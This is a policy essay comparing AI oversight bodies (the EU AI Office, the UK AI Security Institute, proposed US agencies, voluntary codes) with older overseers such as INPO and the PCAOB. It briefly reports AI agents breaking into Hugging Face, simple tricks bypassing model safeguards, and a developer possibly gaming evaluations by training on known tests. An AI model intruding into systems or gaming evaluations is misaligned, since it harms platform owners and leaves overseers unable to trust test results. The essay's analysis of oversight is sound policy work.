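A company that signs the code can use it as a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. The Commission can then check whether the company is keeping to the code, which is simpler for both sides than arguing about what the act's general wording requires. Under the act, the Commission must also take such commitments into account when it sets a fine, though a company that signs can still be fined. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

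Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Its refusal had a limited effect because the act still applied to Meta, whereas a purely voluntary code with no law behind it would have placed no obligations on the company.

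### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

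In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was the most obvious case for using these powers, but the Commission could not open a formal investigation until August. It then moved fairly quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

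Checking answers takes more people than asking questions. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 more staff, but this depends on the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The act also provides for a scientific panel to support the office. The panel was due by August 2025, but its 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

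Three campaign groups, along with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have complained to EU leaders that the AI Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission may also hesitate to fine an American AI developer for political reasons. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

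### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and in June appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. Ministers created it inside a government department, so they did not need Parliament to pass a law.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons why the state should do this work itself. Developers test their own models to no common standard, and some tests require secret knowledge that only governments have, for example about weapons. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because governments could give private testers security clearance, as they routinely do for defence contractors.

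The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced. It tested five models, which it did not name, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. The EU's AI Act had not yet entered into force, and the Commission would not have the power to demand access to a model for another 26 months.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion. It has gone a long way towards solving the staffing problem that slows most agencies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff includes former employees of OpenAI and Google, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it attracts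 such people despite paying less than private companies.

Much of the UK AI Security Institute's work is trying to make models misbehave. In May 2026, a reporter watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

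MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's July 2026 warning that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is. Running a model for longer on a difficult task takes more computing power, so an agency without much money could follow its own procedure perfectly and still pass a dangerous model.

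Because the institute has no statute, ministers could create it quickly and can also redirect it easily. In February 2025, they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and added a team on criminal misuse. DIGIT reported that the institute also stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, which had been core parts of its mission. Parliament did not have to approve these changes. A future minister could narrow the institute's work further, or close it, almost as easily.

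### Access that a foreign government can interrupt

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It tests models before release because developers have agreed to let it, and that agreement has proved fragile. In September 2026, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

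Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access generally. But The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions a letter in which the institute said no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. When access resumed in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He gave some of the credit for the renewed access to a recent summit with King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

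Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. For instance, it could set requirements for private British testing firms, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. Foreign safety institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect, so it has influence that does not depend on the White House. However, none of this would replace access to a dangerous model before its public release.

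The government has started to seek legal powers. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

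People disagree about how much this amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as broad authority to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in wider rules. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, so the extent of the power may not be clear for some time.

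*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require an incident report or halt a release. The committee asks for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using evidence from the institute, and the regulator would enforce their decisions. Keeping the regulator separate seems sensible because companies may be more open with the institute's scientists if those scientists cannot fine them.

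For now, the government is still asking AI companies to act voluntarily. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released at the start of December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing.

### Slow law and fast consent

The EU took longer to pass its law than Britain took to set up its institute, but the law binds companies, whereas the institute depends on their consent. The difference is a little smaller in practice, because the EU relies heavily on a voluntary code and on companies' own reports. The act also does not require companies to submit models for government testing before release, so the British institute sees some models earlier than the AI Office does, as long as its agreements with companies hold.

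A legal right of access might not have protected the UK in September. An American company facing a British statute that conflicted with a White House request could have kept the model off the British market. The EU has more leverage because its market is more than six times as large by population, but it would face the same problem if a company decided that releasing a particular model there was not worth the trouble.

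The EU began with legislation and now wants more technical expertise. Its AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser and is asking for more staff. The UK began with a testing agency, and British MPs now want a statute and a regulator. Testing before legislating has one advantage for a technology that changes this quickly, because an agency that has spent three years testing models can tell legislators what to require. The EU's first draft left out the models that turned out to matter most. The drawback is that the UK could not have stopped a dangerous release at any point in those three years.

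### The proposal for a US Department of AI

In October 2026, Orynbayev called for a full US Department of AI, comparable to the Department of Energy, with its own executive agencies. Before a model's release, the department would make sure that experiments and the launch followed a clear, risk-based framework. Afterwards, it would audit companies and fine those that broke the rules. Orynbayev thinks that working closely with AI companies would help the department's civil servants draft laws faster.

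His main argument is financial. AI investment supports much of the American economy, and he fears that another incident like the one at Hugging Face could drive investors away. He offers little evidence for this, and he notes that the stock market was reaching record highs after the summer's incidents. The argument about staff is stronger, because one "AI czar" in the White House cannot audit several companies, and even the EU's 145 people seem overworked.

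Only Congress can create a federal department, but it can do so quickly. President Carter proposed the Department of Energy in March 1977, and it opened that October. But that department mostly combined existing agencies and their staff. The federal government has far fewer AI specialists to transfer, so an AI department could open on time and still be unable to evaluate AI models for years.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead use an existing agency, the National Security Agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This would prevent a slow review from blocking a release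 indefinitely, but an overloaded agency might fail to stop a dangerous model. Currently, an executive order from June only invites companies to offer such access.

Critics of stronger public bodies worry about delay. Smith argues that regulation already keeps useful models out of Britain, including models that help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the act cannot explain the British figure, and it probably explains only part of the European one. Privacy law and commercial decisions may account for the rest.

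Political misuse is a more serious worry. The White House, which interrupted British testing, had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. A department that could block any release would give a president a much stronger tool for rewarding friendly companies or pressuring allies. Courts and fixed criteria would limit such misuse, but they would also reduce the speed that Orynbayev wants.

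The current president is also the main obstacle to creating such a department. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against the president. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as preventing the theft of model weights, and possibly for whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports.

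## Governance coordinating committees and voluntary rules

Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed a body with even less formal power than the UK's AI Security Institute. Their governance coordinating committee would follow a single technology and try to coordinate the rules others made for it. They first described such committees in 2013, and two years later suggested AI and synthetic biology as pilots because companies and campaigners had not yet taken fixed positions on either. They left open whether a committee should be public, private or mixed, although their closest precedents were outside government.

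### What a committee would do

The original problem was that too many organizations were making rules. In the 2000s, federal agencies, universities, standards bodies and a think-tank project all worked separately on nanotechnology safety, and companies could choose from more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes. Marchant and Wallach thought this led to duplicated work and inconsistent advice.

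A committee would begin by listing the existing programmes and comparing them to find gaps and contradictions. For drones, it might have pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration would not deal with privacy, then asked industry, legislators and advocacy groups how to oversee surveillance and fund that oversight. It would have to look for a voluntary remedy first, and would recommend a law only if it found none that was good enough.

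The committee could not issue rules or fines. It would press an industry to adopt voluntary rules by warning that it would otherwise recommend a more bureaucratic law. This would work only on companies that expect legislators to listen to the committee.

Marchant and Wallach compare their design with the expert panels of the US National Research Council. Those panels have 12 to 20 members with no direct stake in the question. They meet for a year or two, partly in private, and try to reach a consensus. A coordinating committee would deal openly with hundreds of organisations that do have a stake, and would not expect them all to agree. This saves time, but legislators may find it easier to ignore a list of disagreements than an agreed recommendation.

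In the 2018 version, which covered AI and robotics, Wallach and Marchant proposed a global committee with national or regional partners. They also explained how outsiders could enforce voluntary rules. The US Federal Trade Commission can penalise a company that breaks a public promise for deceiving consumers. A court can use a well-known private standard to decide whether a company was careful enough. Insurers had begun to require risk management programmes from firms handling nanomaterials, having learned from asbestos how large an unknown liability could become. Funders can refuse grants, and large buyers can reject suppliers that lack a certificate. The committee's job would be to get these organisations to back the same standards.

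This is the most practical part of the proposal, because it gives voluntary rules consequences without a new law. But the trade commission would struggle to accuse a company of breaking a vague promise, so the threat of enforcement may encourage vague promises. Courts may be more useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies that report on their practices under the G7's Hiroshima framework for advanced AI create a record that courts can read.

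### Who would pay, and why anyone would listen

Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the hardest question. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, charged its industry members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. The council had closed by the time they wrote. They therefore advised against relying on industry alone. The money could come from legislation, a foundation, or a mix of sources, as at the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund together. If companies did pay, a group of neutral experts could decide how to spend the money, as the mobile phone industry had arranged for its safety research.

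None of these options is easy. Legislation would bring back the delay that the committee was meant to avoid. Foundations lose interest or change priorities. The two projects that Marchant and Wallach cite as informal coordinators, one for food biotechnology and one for nanotechnology, each lasted only about six years.

They said the choice of leaders and staff would probably depend on who funded the committee. They hoped a respected figure, such as a retired general or company head, would make it a personal mission. A steering group of officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and members of the public would advise the committee. They also asked to whom the committee would be accountable, and their closest answer was the steering group.

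They acknowledged that influence would be a problem, because people listen to a body that has credibility, and a new body gains credibility partly by being listened to. They expected companies to join in order to learn which products the public would accept. By 2018 they had also noticed that existing AI organisations would stay away if they thought the committee would take over their ideas or authority, so they proposed that it offer services those organisations could not provide alone. They left staffing, funding and evaluation for the parties to negotiate, much as they had in 2015. They admitted that some readers would find the plan "hopelessly naive", but said a pilot was the way to find out whether it was.

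### The Prague congress

The pilot for AI began in 2016 as a project to build global oversight. Wallach and Marchant wanted it to start with a congress, held in a fairly neutral country, that would agree on preliminary guidelines for when people may use algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

The World Technology Network and the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, began planning this International Congress for the Governance of AI in early 2018. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced that up to 450 people would meet at the National Museum from 16 to 18 April 2020. The organisers called the meeting off six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. They first hoped to hold it in May 2021, according to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*, but held two online events that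 spring instead.

The Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021) records the first event, held on 24 March 2021, which introduced a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI. Four weeks later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. ICGAI's website describes the congress as an initiative that ran from 2018 to 2021 and the network as its main proposal. The organisers say they never imagined that the congress itself would govern AI.

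The pandemic was bad luck, but the organisers had already needed more than two years to prepare a first meeting, and after three years they had a proposal for another body. A voluntary organisation can act quickly once it has money and members, but getting them can take as long as drafting a law.

Others borrowed the idea. *Beyond Cost‐Benefit Analysis in the Governance of Synthetic Biology* recommended such committees for that field, and the T20 (2022), a network of think tanks that advises the G20, proposed a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, which Kaspersen and Wallach (2023) sent to the UN's technology envoy, set out a new framework for international governance. No committee based on the 2015 model seems to exist for AI.

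### Who does the coordinating now

Several organisations do parts of a coordinating committee's job. The AI Policy Observatory at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects national AI policies, which is much of what Marchant and Wallach meant by a clearinghouse. In August 2025, the members of the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, a forum for governments and others. But the panel's reports are supposed to avoid prescribing policy, whereas a coordinating committee would find dangerous gaps in the rules and press somebody to close them.

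The newest candidate comes from industry. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of the kind Demis Hassabis had proposed. It might be useful, but it would add another set of rules to coordinate, and its founders would hardly be neutral.

A single coordinator was perhaps always unrealistic. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, thought the search for a single global AI institution had faded and that many people now expected several overlapping ones. The confusion that Marchant and Wallach described persists. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes AI standards, certificates and codes as overlapping and competing for market share. It also names the OECD's AI principles and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an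 organisation, as clear winners. Both became widely accepted without a coordinating committee, which suggests that competition can help determine which rules prevail.

### The Arizona State count

Marchant and Gutierrez of Arizona State University counted 634 soft law programmes in a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists without testing how well it works. The count stopped at the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest.

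About 90 per cent of the 634 programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 30 per cent publicly mentioned a way of enforcing or implementing their rules, but this count is generous. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the review, shows that the mechanisms counted included training employees, setting aside a budget and appointing an internal "champion" for the issue, as well as checks by an outside body. The same account shows that only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, while 79 per cent were statements of principle or recommendations and strategies, which gave an inspector very little to check.

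The Charles Koch Foundation, which has long supported lighter regulation, gave a grant to the university's soft-law project, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021). The results are not especially favourable to soft law, so there is no obvious sign that the funding affected them. A bigger limitation is that the review counted what organisations had written down and could not show whether anybody complied.

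### Did AI companies keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws, but nobody set up a system to check whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and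 Apple came last with 13.

Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit. But four indicators concerned watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated images and sound, and companies that made no such models passed them automatically. Without those four, the average would fall to about 47 per cent. The scores also cannot show which companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments and which would have done the same anyway.

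Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later reached 20. Each agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

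When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. Nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 still had not published a framework, although this was the easiest part of the promise for them to keep and for outsiders to check.

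A company can also change a framework after publishing it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as it announced the change and judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols.

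### The least bad option

Marchant would not be very surprised by this record. In his article for the Carnegie Council, he adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except all the others. On this view, weak rules are better than waiting many years for a statute. Thierer similarly calls soft law the "second-best option".

The White House scores broadly fit Marchant's own worry that companies will not follow guidelines that cost them money. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and 11 companies published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. Those 11 may have kept their protections secret, since describing a defence in detail can help a thief. But secrecy cannot explain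 why eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws, because people need to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

Competition makes costly promises harder to keep. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a rival can undercut a company that spends money on safety, and that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. A company may be sincere when it signs up to voluntary rules and still weaken its policy a year later. A coordinating committee could publicise the change and perhaps persuade an insurer to react, but it could not stop the company.

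The White House has also made it easier for companies to ignore voluntary rules. Its June 2026 order on reviewing unreleased models, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a textbook example of soft law, rules out mandatory licensing. The prospect of licensing was one threat that might have persuaded a reluctant company to take part. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said the voluntary accord that followed in September was "no substitute for hard law", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself on safety*.

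Even Thierer, who defends soft law, accepts that some technologies need immediate formal regulation, and perhaps prohibition. He thinks the case for restricting a technology is strongest when the harm is likely, catastrophic or irreversible. Guidelines on explaining automated decisions to customers can reasonably start as voluntary, since a company can correct a mistake later. A voluntary promise is less adequate for preventing the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single company could cause irreversible harm by breaking it.

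## What older private and mixed overseers achieved

Other industries have had to decide how far companies can police themselves, and people designing AI institutions often cite five of the resulting overseers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines the American nuclear industry's private inspectorate as a model for AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, treat credit rating agencies as a warning and compare how three other bodies are funded.

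| Body | Founding event | Time from event to operation | Who pays | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | About a year | Member utilities | Dearer insurance, pressure from other members, a word with the regulator |
| Credit rating agencies | None; Moody's rated its first bonds in 1909 | – | Since the 1970s, mainly the companies they rate | A low rating |
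| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | About a year and a half | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory levy | Fines and bans for auditors |
| International Accord | Rana Plaza factory collapse, April 2013 | Three weeks to the first signatures, about ten months to full inspections | Clothing brands that sign | Loss of orders for factories, arbitration against brands |
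| Meta's Oversight Board | None; Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan in November 2018 | Almost two years from the announcement | Meta, through a trust | An order to restore or remove a post |

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. It released little radiation, but it turned much of the public against nuclear power. Within weeks, the utilities formed a committee of eight senior executives to coordinate their response, as a National Academies publication records. The utilities incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before a presidential commission published its final report on the accident, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, although Claims Journal (2010) credits the commission with recommending INPO. INPO began inspecting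 plants in 1980.

INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other plants, so they know where operators cut corners. INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan, according to Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. In 2011, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade. It keeps the reports confidential but shows chief executives one another's grades at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades.

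INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and some members challenged it in its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a think tank. INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that belongs to the utilities, sells policies only to INPO members, so a utility that left INPO would have to find another insurer for its plants.

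Beyond the insurer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a licence. Peer pressure had evidently not been enough when INPO, by Trout's account, once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

The usual explanation for INPO's success is that a bad accident at any reactor threatens every owner, because voters and regulators do not distinguish carefully between reactors. Trout describes this with the phrase "hostages of each other," borrowed from the title of Joseph Rees's book about the industry. The utilities of 1979 were also mostly local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor, and none could win another's customers after an accident.

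Accounts differ on what made the utilities recognise this. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and has little respect for the NRC, credits the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all plant owners contribute to the damages after a major accident at any one of them. But Trout points out that Congress added this provision in 1975. The owners did not create a joint inspectorate until they had suffered an accident and begun paying premiums in advance. This suggests that making AI developers liable for one another's disasters may not be enough to make them cooperate before the first one.

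INPO's record is good, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, also credits INPO and calls its inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. But over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. INPO's inspections and the NRC's also both missed a hole that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found it in 2002, only a thin lining was holding in the coolant.

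INPO's current difficulty is getting newcomers to join. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. Some told Camacho that they might join later, and one first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Marlin, 2026), a forum post, relays TerraPower's announcement that it had become an operating member in July. A start-up that has never run a reactor has not seen any benefit from INPO, and it is less likely than an old utility to think that another company's accident could ruin it.

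The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh defends this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's success is helping to justify a weaker NRC, even though the NRC is part of why INPO succeeded.

The oil industry shows how much an overseer's success depends on its setting. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a drilling safety institute modelled on INPO, to supplement stronger federal regulation. The commission thought oil companies had a similar self-interest in safety, since one careless driller could damage the whole industry. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission also had a reservation, because the 66 American nuclear sites had only 26 owners and the oil industry was much less concentrated. The commission wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum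 Institute, because the institute is the industry's main lobbyist, but in 2011 the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety itself.

### Auditors and the end of peer review

American accountants had peer review before nuclear operators did. From 1977, the big audit firms inspected one another, supervised by a Public Oversight Board that the profession funded. In 2000, the board wanted to investigate whether auditors were too close to their clients, but the profession's representatives refused to pay for the work. Around the time that Enron, an energy company with fraudulent accounts, went bankrupt, Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and passed it.

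Peer review failed for auditors partly because one firm's failure does not threaten the others the way an accident at one nuclear plant threatens the rest. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, investors still needed audits, so its clients moved to the surviving firms. Firms therefore gained business from a rival's disgrace, and a firm that reviewed another harshly risked a harsh review in return.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to an even larger accounting fraud. The act created the PCAOB as a private non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes offenders (SEC, 2026). It began limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003.

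Listed companies and brokers have to pay for the PCAOB. In January 2026, the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for the year and a levy of $306 million. A company that dislikes an inspection of its auditor cannot withhold its share. The PCAOB has to publish a report on every inspection of an audit firm that works for listed companies. For the largest firms, which it inspects every year, the reports show the percentage of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

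For the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), that percentage rose from 12 in 2020 to 26 in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. In 2025, it was 8. Inspectors choose audits mainly for their risk, so these numbers do not describe an average audit (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY improved most, from 28 per cent to 5, and attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

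*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that the overseer may have weakened instead. On the earlier trend, the rate for 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The article puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and the author checked. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board before the reports came out, and an audit firm can privately ask the board to change a draft finding.

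The new members cannot explain all of the improvement, however, because the PCAOB had announced encouraging preliminary results in 2025, before they arrived. Inspectors also continued to find many faults elsewhere. About a third of the inspected audits at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were deficient, as were 66 per cent of the brokerage audits that the PCAOB selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the largest firms improved or received special treatment, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

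Foreign companies listed in the United States provide a better test of the PCAOB. They also need audits, but some countries refused to let American inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. This is reasonably strong evidence that the prospect of inspection changes behaviour.

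Inspection also gives firms a reason to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and reworked files before the inspectors arrived. Some of the lists came from staff whom KPMG had hired from the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned which tests an evaluator planned to run could do something similar by training its model on them.

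The PCAOB's main weakness is that it depends on politicians. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that the provision failed in the Senate only because it broke a procedural rule for budget bills. The SEC then cut the compulsory levy that funds the board by 18.4 per cent for 2026. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB expected to end the year with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. Audited companies cannot withdraw their money from the board, but they can still lobby the government that sets the levy.

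Discipline is also slow. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until it decides them, and the SEC's chief accountant complained in March 2026 that firms "slow roll" the proceedings to delay publicity. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests the SEC may be preparing to take over much of this work.

### Credit ratings and the failure of issuer-pays

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. At first they sold their ratings to investors, but later they began charging the bonds' issuers instead. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee, dates this change to 1970, although Standard & Poor's did not charge companies for rating their bonds until 1974.

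Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used that four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase occurred where the conflict of interest was greatest, for example where the agency could expect a large fee.

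Governments made the ratings matter more. From 1975, the SEC relied on ratings from agencies it recognised, and many banks, insurers and pension funds could hold only highly rated assets. Issuers therefore needed a good rating to sell their securities, whether or not investors believed it. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also notes that a statute barred the SEC from examining the substance of the agencies' rating models. The state therefore could not check how well these private companies performed the public function it had given them.

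In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and asked the agencies to rate them. In 2006 and 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 of these securities. A few large banks supplied most of this business, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its next deal to another agency. Beginning in July 2007, the two agencies downgraded to junk the vast majority of the mortgage securities they had rated AAA, the safest grade.

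The agencies blamed an unprecedented fall in house prices that surprised almost everyone. This explanation is partly fair, because investors with no fees at stake made the same mistake. But the Senate investigators found that analysts at both agencies knew of the growing risks, and that accurate ratings would have cost the agencies business.

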